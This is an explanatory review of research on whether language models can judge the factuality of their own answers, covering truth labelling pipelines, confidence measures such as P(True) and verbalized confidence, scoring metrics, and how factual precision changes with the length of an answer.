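# Can a language model judge the factuality of its own answers, and does length make it worse?

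## What self-judgment is and how its accuracy is measured

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and the result reads smoothly whether or not it is true. A six-paragraph biography of a little-known architect, for example, may state the right nationality and the wrong university in the same tone. Giving the biography back to the model and asking which parts are true takes seconds, far less time than a person would need to check every detail against sources.

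A self-judgment is a model's verdict on whether text it wrote is factually correct. If such verdicts were reliable, a developer could use them to flag doubtful sentences, or to train the next version of the model without paying fact-checkers. To test their reliability, a researcher has to decide what counts as true, how to ask the model for its verdict and how to score that verdict. Changing any of these choices can make a good judge score badly.

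### Factual according to what?

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) judges a claim by whether a chosen source of knowledge, in this case English Wikipedia, supports it, rather than by whether it is true in general. The same claim can therefore be supported by a web search and unsupported by Wikipedia. The label can also depend on the date, as with "Alice is the CEO of Company X". *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Japanese test set built from questions about misleading social media posts, and the answers to 46% of those questions can change over time.

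Factuality in this sense differs from consistency, which only requires that a model give the same answer each time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) put 100 trivia questions to two commercial models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and then drew three more answers to each question. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong and repeated the mistake in all three extra answers on four of them. Sonnet got eight wrong and did the same on two.

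An answer can be sincere without being factual. A person who repeats a wrong date learnt at school is sincere but mistaken, and a model can likewise report exactly what it learnt in training and still be wrong. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use "honesty" as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge and non-deceptiveness. But when they ask a model whether its own answer is correct, they mean correct by the accepted truth about the world.

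A factual answer can also be unhelpful. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with a reward that counts supported claims, then asked it for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. The factuality part of the reward was 0.93, out of a maximum just below 1.

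### Four ways to get a verdict

The simplest method is to ask the model whether a statement is true or false. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of this question. The first showed the model the bare claim. The second turned the claim into a question with a proposed answer ("What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?", "American"). The third added the option "None of the above" to the second. The first two versions gave similar results. With the third, the model no longer accepted many of the true claims it had accepted before, but it still accepted almost all of the false ones.

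P(True) replaces the yes or no with a probability. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, then measure the probability the model assigns to (A) as the next token. Nothing in the prompt marks the proposed answer as the model's own, and the researchers point out that their models had no way to distinguish text they had written from text supplied by someone else. "Self-judgment" therefore means that a model judges text it produced, whether or not it recognizes that text as its own.

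Reading a model's token probabilities requires access to its internals or a provider that exposes them. Without either, researchers ask for verbalized confidence, a rating that the model writes in its reply. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses both a percentage and a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high". The model can write its rating along with the answer or in a second pass, after the answer is fixed. Meyer and colleagues call their second-pass score P(True), but it is a number the model wrote, because they had no access to token probabilities. They also found that rewording the request for a score, with the answer held fixed, moved the scores of 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

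Agreement among repeated samples is the only one of these methods that doesn't ask the model about truth. The researcher asks the original question several more times and counts how often the new answers match the old one. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this method, under the name self-consistency, alongside P(True) and verbalized confidence. Because it uses consistency as a confidence score, it cannot detect the repeated trivia mistakes described above.

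### Where the truth labels come from

A verdict needs something to be right or wrong about. For a trivia question there is a reference answer. For a biography, which mixes true and false material, one label for the whole text would hide most of what matters, so researchers split it into claims: short statements, each carrying one piece of information that a checker can verify by itself. (Many papers call them atomic facts or atomic claims.)

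Many later studies reuse the FActScore procedure or react against it. Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems, including the ChatGPT of the time, for a biography of each. A language model split the biographies into claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators, recruited for their fact-checking experience, then compared each claim with Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. For example, one sentence listing television shows in which the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared was split into eight claims. The annotators marked four as supported and two as not supported, because those two named shows that were not among her credits on Wikipedia. They marked the remaining two, which stated that those shows were television shows, as irrelevant because they depended on the unsupported claims. ChatGPT averaged 4.4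 claims per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

If a response contains T claims and the source supports S of them, its factual precision is S/T. A model's FActScore is the average factual precision of its responses, excluding those in which it declined to answer. This definition assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that all claims weigh the same and that the source does not contradict itself.

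Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so researchers soon automated it. *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses a language model with a search engine. The model splits the response into claims and rewrites vague ones so that they can be understood on their own. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, searches Google for evidence about the rest, and decides whether the results support each one. This is an external check, meaning verification against sources outside the model. A language model also gives the verdict in self-judgment, but without search results to base it on.

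A biography consisting of one true sentence has perfect factual precision, so Wei and colleagues also measure recall. They choose a number K of supported claims that a reader would want and define recall as S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the response. They then combine precision and recall into a single score.

### The labels contain errors

Min and colleagues had pairs of people label a tenth of their data, and the pairs agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which system had written the biography. About 70% of the disagreements came from debatable claims, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman, who produced one music video, was a producer. SAFE agreed with crowdsourced human labels on 72% of roughly 16,000 claims. That figure understates its accuracy, because SAFE was right in 76 of 100 randomly sampled disagreements. Niwa and colleagues did better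 with a fixed list of trusted websites and three professional annotators. When two more people relabelled 50 claims using the passages already found, all the labels matched on 94% of them.

Some of this is ordinary human error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes the mistakes that all annotators make on an ambiguous claim from the slips of one tired annotator, who may call the same claim false one day and unverifiable the next. Missing evidence causes more systematic errors. In the Japanese test set, 29% of claims were labeled "not enough information", although annotators nearly always had pages to read. Many procedures have no such label and count these claims as false. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about obscure people, none of them supported by Wikipedia, searched the whole web for evidence, and found that 3 were true.

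A "false" label from an automatic pipeline deserves much less trust than a "true" one. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, a later relative of SAFE that extracts only checkable claims and compares each with ten search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted and only 65% of those it had rejected. The error rate for rejected claims was higher in a small test by Meyer and colleagues. A language model given the Wikipedia article marked 20 of 100 biography claims as contradicted, and manual inspection found that 15 of those labels were wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) attributes 32 of 36 disagreements between an automatic checker and one benchmark to probable noise in the benchmark.

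### A judge and one hundred claims

Suppose a model writes biographies containing 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false, and then judges each claim itself. It accepts 90% of the true claims and rejects 50% of the false ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| False claims | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The acceptance rate on true claims is 72 out of 80, or 90%. The false alarm rate, the share of true claims that the judge calls false, is the remaining 10%. The error detection rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Tu and colleagues call the acceptance rate "Self-Known" and the error detection rate "Self-Unknown".

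The judge is right on 82 claims: it accepts 72 true claims and rejects 10 false ones. A judge that accepts every claim is right on 80. Their raw accuracy differs by two points, even though the first judge catches half of all errors and the second catches none.

A user who sees only the verdicts needs to know how often each one is right, which the table's columns show. Of the 82 claims that the judge accepts, 72 (87.8%) are true, slightly more than the 80% of all claims that are true. Of the 18 that it rejects, 10 (55.6%) are false, compared with 20% of all claims. Rejection is therefore the more informative verdict, but deleting every rejected claim would also remove eight true ones.

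These column figures depend heavily on how common errors are. With the judge's two rates held fixed:

| Share of claims that are true | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | Accepted claims that are true | Rejected claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 64.3% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 82% | 80% | 87.8% | 55.6% |
| 95% | 88% | 95% | 97.2% | 20.8% |

In the last row, the judge is less accurate than no judge at all, although its ability has not changed. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of self-judgment, and comparing it between an error-free topic and one with many errors is misleading. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends a measure that does not depend on the error rate, Youden's J, which is the acceptance rate on true claims plus the error detection rate, minus one. J is 0.4 for this judge in every row and 0 for the judge that accepts everything.

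A study that reports only the total number of claims a judge accepts doesn't show whether the judge can identify which claims are wrong, because opposite errors can cancel. Here the judge accepts 82 claims when 80 are true, so its estimate of factual precision is off by only two points. Yet 18 of its verdicts are wrong, since it rejects 8 true claims and accepts 10 false ones. Min and colleagues found this problem with their automatic checkers. ChatGPT with retrieved Wikipedia passages was the best at judging individual claims, but its mistakes were mostly false claims it accepted, which inflated the overall score. A weaker checker that made errors in both directions sometimes gave a more accurate total.

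Label errors affect all of these measurements. If a study has 80 claims labelled true and 20 labelled false, and its labels are as reliable as VeriScore's were in the audit, seven of the 20 "false" claims are actually true. A perfect judge would accept those seven, and the study would report an error detection rate of 65%. Self-judgment may therefore be somewhat better at catching errors than its published scores, at least where the labels came from an automatic pipeline. Label errors can also make self-judgment look better than it is, if the labelling model and the judge share misconceptions.

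### Ranking and calibration

P(True) and verbalized confidence both produce scores. We can test whether true claims get higher scores than false ones and, separately, whether the scores match how often the claims are true, so that about 80% of claims scored at 0.8 are true.

AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The yes-or-no judge also has an AUROC. If we draw a true and a false claim at random, the judge accepts only the true one 45% of the time and only the false one 5% of the time. The remaining 50% of draws are ties, so its AUROC is 0.45 plus 0.25, or 0.70.

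Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence should be true. The usual summary is expected calibration error. Claims are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of claims in each. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). It reflects both ranking and calibration, and lower is better.

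Here are three ways of attaching confidence to the same 100 claims:

| Confidence given | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| 90% to accepted claims, 40% to rejected ones | 0.026 | 0.70 | 0.133 |
| 99% to accepted claims, 95% to rejected ones | 0.183 | 0.70 | 0.189 |

The first line is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, a possibility that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. The numbers in the last line are far too high, but they rank the claims exactly as well as those in the line above, so they are just as useful for deciding what to check first.

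In real models too, confidence signals can have similar calibration errors but differ in resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a verbal, a behavioural and an internal signal. Their calibration errors all lay between 0.036 and 0.043, with no reliable difference among them, but the behavioural signal, which is based on agreement among answers, had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one.

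Calibration error also depends on how accurate the answers are. Yang and colleagues consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q when a fraction a of its answers are right. If the model is overconfident, its calibration error is q minus a. A model that gives every claim 90% confidence has an error of 0.05 when 85% of the claims are true and 0.30 when 60% are. So if longer answers contain more false claims, an overconfident model's calibration will look worse on them even if its way of assigning confidence hasn't changed.

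### What self-grading takes for granted

Four claims must be true to justify letting a model grade its own long answers, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A model can recognize its own errors. On text that it wrote itself, its error detection rate has to exceed its false alarm rate by a useful margin. Most of the encouraging evidence concerns short answers to single questions.
2. This ability carries over to claims in long answers. A claim cut out of a biography may concern an obscure detail that no one would have thought to ask about, and it may have lost the context that made it clear.
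3. Claim judgments combine into a useful verdict. They may not. If the judge in the example reads a biography of 20 true claims, and its false alarms fall independently, it will accept all 20 only about 12% of the time.
4. The judge's errors do not coincide with the author's. When one model fills both roles, the misremembered fact that put a false claim into the biography may also lead the judge to accept it, and asking again would not help.

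## Judging a single short answer

A model has the best chance of judging its own answer correctly when the answer is short and responds to a single question. "Who was the third president of the United States?" has one right answer, and the model replies with just a name, so no surrounding text complicates the judgment. If models can't recognize their own errors in this case, we shouldn't expect them to do so in a biography.

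### The origin of P(True)

The practice of asking a model for the probability that its answer is true, or P(True), goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used models of up to 52 billion parameters, trained only to continue text and not to act as assistants. The models completed tasks including trivia, arithmetic and programming, then judged their own answers. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this gap was wider for larger models.

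The models needed help to do this. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for a typical answer. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. For example, a model can more easily reject "James Monroe" as the third US president when two of its other attempts are "Thomas Jefferson". Showing several attempts helped less with programs and written-out maths solutions.

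Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false. The difference arises partly because a model tends to write the answer it rates most plausible, so most of its wrong answers are ones it rates as plausible.

They also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. On trivia questions not used in training, its predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864. So a judge can get a good AUROC just by detecting obscure questions. This still helps decide which trivia answers to check first, but it would help much less within a biography of an obscure person, where nearly every claim is hard.

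### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

A model can reject an answer it has just given because producing an answer and checking one are different tasks. To produce a name, the model has to pick the right tokens one after another from its whole vocabulary, while to check the name it only has to choose between "true" and "false". Similarly, people can recognize a name on a list even when they couldn't have recalled it.

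*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models store but fail to recall. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage preceding it in the original article. It counted as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without intermediate reasoning, failed to recall 25% to 33%.

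Backward questions like the one about the Boardwalk were harder than forward ones when the models had to produce the answer, but not when the questions were multiple choice. So the models could recognize answers that they couldn't produce.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate how well a model judges a single answer, though, because they show it the right option and it only has to prefer that option to the others. A model judging its own answer has no alternatives to compare it with. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model was biased against choosing that option.

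Models also carry information about truth that a direct question doesn't bring out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three open models. It trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was right. The probe was scored on how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones to the same question, so it could not score well by spotting obscure questions. On average, it did 40% better in relative terms than P(True) or the probability of the answer's text. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

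That last result is striking, but the test differs considerably from self-judgment. The researchers trained the probe on labelled answers and had to add the missing right answers by hand. A model checking its own wrong answer sees only that answer, so it has to reject it without a right one for comparison. Being able to recognize a right answer doesn't guarantee that it will.

### How a fact is learned, forgotten and replaced

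Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced both abilities through training. They invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, because nobody can say how often a real fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and trained four open model families on them (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), each in two sizes, 3 to 4 billion and 11 to 14 billion parameters. The training text contained only statements. In the tests, the model had to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

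In the first phase, models in every family and at both sizes learned to verify answers before they learned to generate them. For a while, a model could confirm a cure that it could not yet name. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had it at the end. The loss, the error measure that developers normally watch during training, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

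The second phase continued training on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to verify it declined slowly and then levelled off, higher in the larger models. So even after training has closed the gap between naming an answer and verifying it, forgetting can reopen that gap.

In the third phase, the researchers rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer. The models then named the new cure, but they confirmed both cures when asked about each separately. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The training text never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real text rarely does either. For example, an article announcing a new chief executive doesn't usually add that earlier articles are now false. A model judging answers in this state will accept an outdated answer as readily as a current one.

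To see whether commercial models behave similarly, the researchers used real facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, final scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. They made false statements by altering the true figures, for example by changing a final score by one to ten points. The table gives averages over the three kinds of fact.

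| Model | Produces the right answer | Accepts true statements | Rejects false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accept the same share of true statements, but Gemini accepts fewer false ones, so its Youden's J is higher (0.65, against 0.46 for GPT-5.4). Verification outperformed generation most on facts with moderate coverage. Both were good on recent share prices and poor on old lottery draws. An earlier test of Qwen 2 by other researchers, using a standard set of questions, found no gap between verification and generation. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the facts in those questions appeared often enough in the model's training data for generation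 to be as accurate as verification.

More reasoning did not help much. At medium instead of low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%. Its ability to produce answers barely changed. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models stored but could not recall directly, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning, and their facts were not mostly numbers.

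Several of the models declined to name old lottery numbers, but none abstained when asked whether a proposed set of numbers was right.

The researchers also found a milder form of the multi-verse state in these models. When asked whether a song had held a certain position in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

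### Supplied answers and the model's own

In all of these tests the researchers supplied the candidate answer. Davidson and colleagues treat this as one of two cases and give a formula for each. Let A be the probability that the model accepts a right answer and D the probability that it rejects a wrong one, both averaged over the facts. If a user proposes a wrong answer with probability α_u, the value of the model's verdicts is

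U_V = (1 − α_u) × A + α_u × D

From this they subtract the larger of α_u and 1 − α_u, which is what a judge would score by always giving the likelier verdict. In the other case the model proposes the answer itself. The share of wrong candidates is then its own error rate, α_m = 1 − U_G, where U_G is the probability that it answers correctly:

U_SV = (1 − α_m) × A + α_m × D

They define the gain from self-checking as U_SV − U_G.

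For example, GPT-5.4 gave the right score only half the time when asked directly about NBA games from around 2013. When asked to judge a proposed score, it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If they ask the model about each score separately, and the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. It accepts both about 10% of the time and rejects both in the remaining cases.

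Since the model is wrong half the time, α_m is 0.5. If the user is also wrong half the time, both formulas give 0.84, provided that D stays the same. There is little reason to expect that, because the wrong scores in the test were random alterations of the right one, while the model's own wrong scores were plausible enough for it to generate. If it rejected only 40% of them, U_SV would fall to 0.60, and at 20% its verdicts would be no better than guessing. Davidson and colleagues did not test methods in which a model checks its own answers. The 2022 finding that models judge smaller models' answers more easily than their own suggests that D is lower for a model's own errors, and a false memory that affects both its answer and its verdict would lower D further.

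One weakness of the gain formula is that it leaves out the correction for easy guessing. A model asked about old lottery draws is almost always wrong, so a judge that rejects every answer gets a U_SV close to 1 and a huge apparent gain, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Ninety-nine trivia questions

Meyer and colleagues did test models on their own answers, in the trivia experiment described earlier. They used 99 questions from TriviaQA, a standard set, after excluding one about where French fries come from because its answer is disputed. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer, then rated that same answer in a second pass. The table shows the AUROC of each signal.

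| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Rating in a second pass | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

A confidence figure that takes almost no extra computation was nearly always higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. The second pass helped Sonnet slightly but hurt DeepSeek, whose ratings became much too low, averaging 0.776 when 91% of its answers were right. Averaging stated confidence with agreement raised one model's score and lowered the other's, but neither change was statistically reliable.

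Agreement did badly because the models repeated some of their mistakes. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers had unanimous support, and a right answer can at best tie with those. Even if agreement had ranked the other five below every right answer, its AUROC could not have exceeded (5 + 4 × 0.5)/9, or 0.78. The observed AUROC was 0.765, close to that maximum. More samples might have broken some of the ties.

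These figures rest on very few errors. Each wrong answer accounts for a ninth of DeepSeek's AUROC and an eighth of Sonnet's. If one DeepSeek error had moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, its AUROC would have fallen from 0.956 to about 0.85. Meyer and colleagues call their intervals descriptive for this reason. The results show that self-judgment can work well on easy trivia, where these models are right more than nine times in ten, but they don't establish which signal is best.

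Faulty labels would also have changed the results. The automatic scoring compared each answer with a list of accepted spellings and marked several right answers as wrong, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". In another case, the model correctly answered that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won eight Grand Slam titles, but the reference answer was ten. The researchers checked every answer marked wrong and changed four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's to correct, which raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9% and Sonnet's from 88% to 91.9%.

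When a right answer is mislabelled as wrong, the model's confidence in it looks like overconfidence. If DeepSeek's four mislabelled answers had the same spread of confidence as its other right answers, leaving them uncorrected would have lowered its AUROC from 0.956 to about 0.82. But the researchers did not recheck the answers that the automatic scoring had accepted, so a wrong answer that matched a faulty reference would still count as right.

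### The wording of the question

Meyer and colleagues tested two rewordings. In the direct version, they asked for the probability of being right, from 0 to 100. In the reversed version, they asked for the probability of being wrong and subtracted it from one. Rewording changed scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. It also changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, though in no consistent direction. The direct version raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927, and the reversed version lowered Sonnet's to 0.909.

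Smaller models can be far more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared two prompts for P(True) on multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions. One asked whether the proposed answer was correct, and the other presented the task as an audit. On the same questions and chosen answers, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.548, close to chance, with the plain question and 0.620 with the audit version.

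A user who wants to hide every answer below a certain confidence level therefore has to choose the threshold for one exact prompt and test it again after any change to the wording. Two studies may also disagree only because they use different prompts. To address one form of this problem, Davidson and colleagues ask both whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, which reveals whether the model tends to say yes regardless of the question.

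### Larger tests give lower figures

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks, three of them multiple choice. Verbalized confidence predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.77, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. After giving an answer and a confidence rating, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to pass it on to a user or reply "I don't know". Confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

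This result could arise even if confidence were only a rough estimate of whether the answer is right. If a model withholds every answer whose estimate falls below some threshold, the estimate will predict the decision better than it predicts the truth. Kumaran tested this explanation on four models that do not reason before answering, by removing from the confidence ratings whatever the token probabilities of the answers could account for. What remained still predicted the later decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with 0.49. So part of a stated confidence seems to reflect a readiness to stand by the answer that is unrelated to whether the answer is true.

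Token probabilities also predicted whether an answer was correct better than verbalized confidence did in these four models, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. In reasoning models, verbalized confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tests 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The eight Claude models have overall AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.81. The range is wider on the questions classed as factual, from 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6.

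Several things could explain why Meyer and colleagues got AUROCs above 0.9. Their questions were easy for the models, and the few the models got wrong may have been obviously obscure. Kumaran's non-reasoning models, by contrast, got between 29% and 65% of their questions right. Multiple choice also allows lucky guesses, which count as right but should get low confidence, so they lower the AUROC even when a model judges its confidence accurately. Lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation, since one of Kumaran's benchmarks required free-form answers to very hard questions.

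How well a model judges its own answers also depends on the kind of error. In Phalod's experiments, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.886 on questions that call for reasoning and general knowledge, but only 0.667 on questions about popular misconceptions. TinyLlama, a much smaller model, scored 0.363 on the misconception questions, meaning it usually rated its wrong answers above its right ones. These are small open models, and stronger ones may do better.

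No single way of asking works best everywhere. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), which concerns questions about tables rather than remembered facts, reports an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) on three models. For one of them, Gemini, verbalized confidence reached 0.812 and P(True) only 0.507. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares the signals on 50 very hard science questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among samples, 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the differences were well within the margin of error.

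Models can therefore recognize their own errors to a modest degree. On most of these tests, they rank their right answers above their wrong ones more often than chance, and an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 is common for the stronger models. The judge in the earlier example, which caught half of all errors, had an AUROC of 0.70. That is good enough for deciding which answers to check first, but a poor basis for publishing the rest unchecked.

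### A first step towards biographies

Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek Flash write five separate claims about each of 20 people from Min and colleagues' FActScore list and state its confidence in each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia article without seeing the confidence. After the researchers corrected its "contradicted" labels by hand, 83 claims were supported, five were contradicted and 12 could not be decided from the article.

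Mean confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the five contradicted ones, one of which had a confidence of at least 0.90. The AUROC was 0.884, but each contradicted claim accounts for a fifth of it, so this result can neither confirm nor rule out a fall in performance from short answers to long ones. The task was also easier than judging a real biography, because DeepSeek Flash did not have to write connected prose and, with only five claims to make about each person, could keep to the facts it was surest of.

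## Why longer answers contain more errors

A 500-word biography usually contains more false claims than a 100-word one because it contains more claims. That alone doesn't make any single claim less trustworthy. It would be more worrying if factual precision, the share of claims that are true, fell as answers grew longer. Even that wouldn't mean the model had become worse at finding false claims, though it can appear to get worse on long answers when only the number of errors has changed.

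### Factual precision at five lengths

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write about the same subjects at five lengths. To label the results, they built BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), which splits an answer into claims and compares each with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a claim, BAFE searches Google for evidence, much as SAFE does, but only once per claim. A claim that fails both checks counts as an error. The second check can find support that the first page lacks. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, which Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't support but the film's page does.

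Three people with full access to the internet labelled 786 claims from 18 biographies. BAFE agreed with their majority verdict on 89.3% of the claims, compared with 84.5% for SAFE and 70.0% for the automatic version of FActScore. All three annotators agreed on 685 claims. In a sample of 50 disagreements, about a quarter came from annotators' mistakes, and the rest came from ambiguous claims or differences in strictness.

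The main experiment covered the 183 people from the FActScore study and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus and the Boston Tea Party. The prompts were identical except for an instruction to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. In the biographies, factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

More than half of the fall in the biographies' precision came with the second hundred words. If claims are equally dense throughout and a longer biography only adds to a shorter one, the second hundred words have a precision of about 90% and the next three hundred about 89%. So the pattern looks more like an unusually accurate opening than a steady decline. A later experiment in the same paper fits this. The first sentence of a biography had a precision of 97.1%, the second 92.0%, and all sentences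 after the first averaged 90.8%.

I trust the direction of these results more than their exact size. Longer answers probably contain more obscure claims that are harder to find evidence for, so BAFE may reject more true claims in them and exaggerate the drop in accuracy.

An instruction about length also changes which facts a model includes. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that two instruction-tuned models hallucinated (made things up) in 83.6% and 72.8% of their responses to an ordinary prompt. When the prompt asked for a set length and structure, with a limit of 256 tokens, the rates fell to 12.3% and 14.8%. A base model that didn't follow the instruction barely improved, from 92.9% to 90.4%. An experiment that varies the requested length therefore also varies the selection of facts, which is one of the explanations Zhao and colleagues went on to test.

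### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model continues from the text it has already written, so an early false claim could lead to others. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with yes-or-no questions that the models of the time usually answered before reasoning. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no, then justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When asked about such supporting claims in a new session, GPT-4 recognized 87% of its false ones and ChatGPT 67%. If most errors in long answers arose this way, self-judgment would have a good chance of catching them, because the model can often recognize the false claim when its earlier answer is no longer in the context.

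A biography is more loosely connected than a proof, though. A wrong birth year doesn't require a wrong list of films. Zhao and colleagues tested for propagation in biographies by marking each claim x_t as 0 if supported and 1 if not, then measuring how strongly errors k claims apart go together:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the error rate of that biography, so a high error rate throughout a biography doesn't by itself produce a high value. For neighbouring claims (k = 1), the average was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For claims further apart, it was close to zero.

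Zhao and colleagues call this effect weak, but a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring claims is stronger than it sounds when errors are rare. If 10% of claims are false, it means that a claim is false 19% of the time after a false one and 9% of the time after a true one. Some of this may come from how the evaluator splits sentences, since one wrong detail can produce two neighbouring false claims. The effect also disappears after one claim, so it can't explain a decline over hundreds of words.

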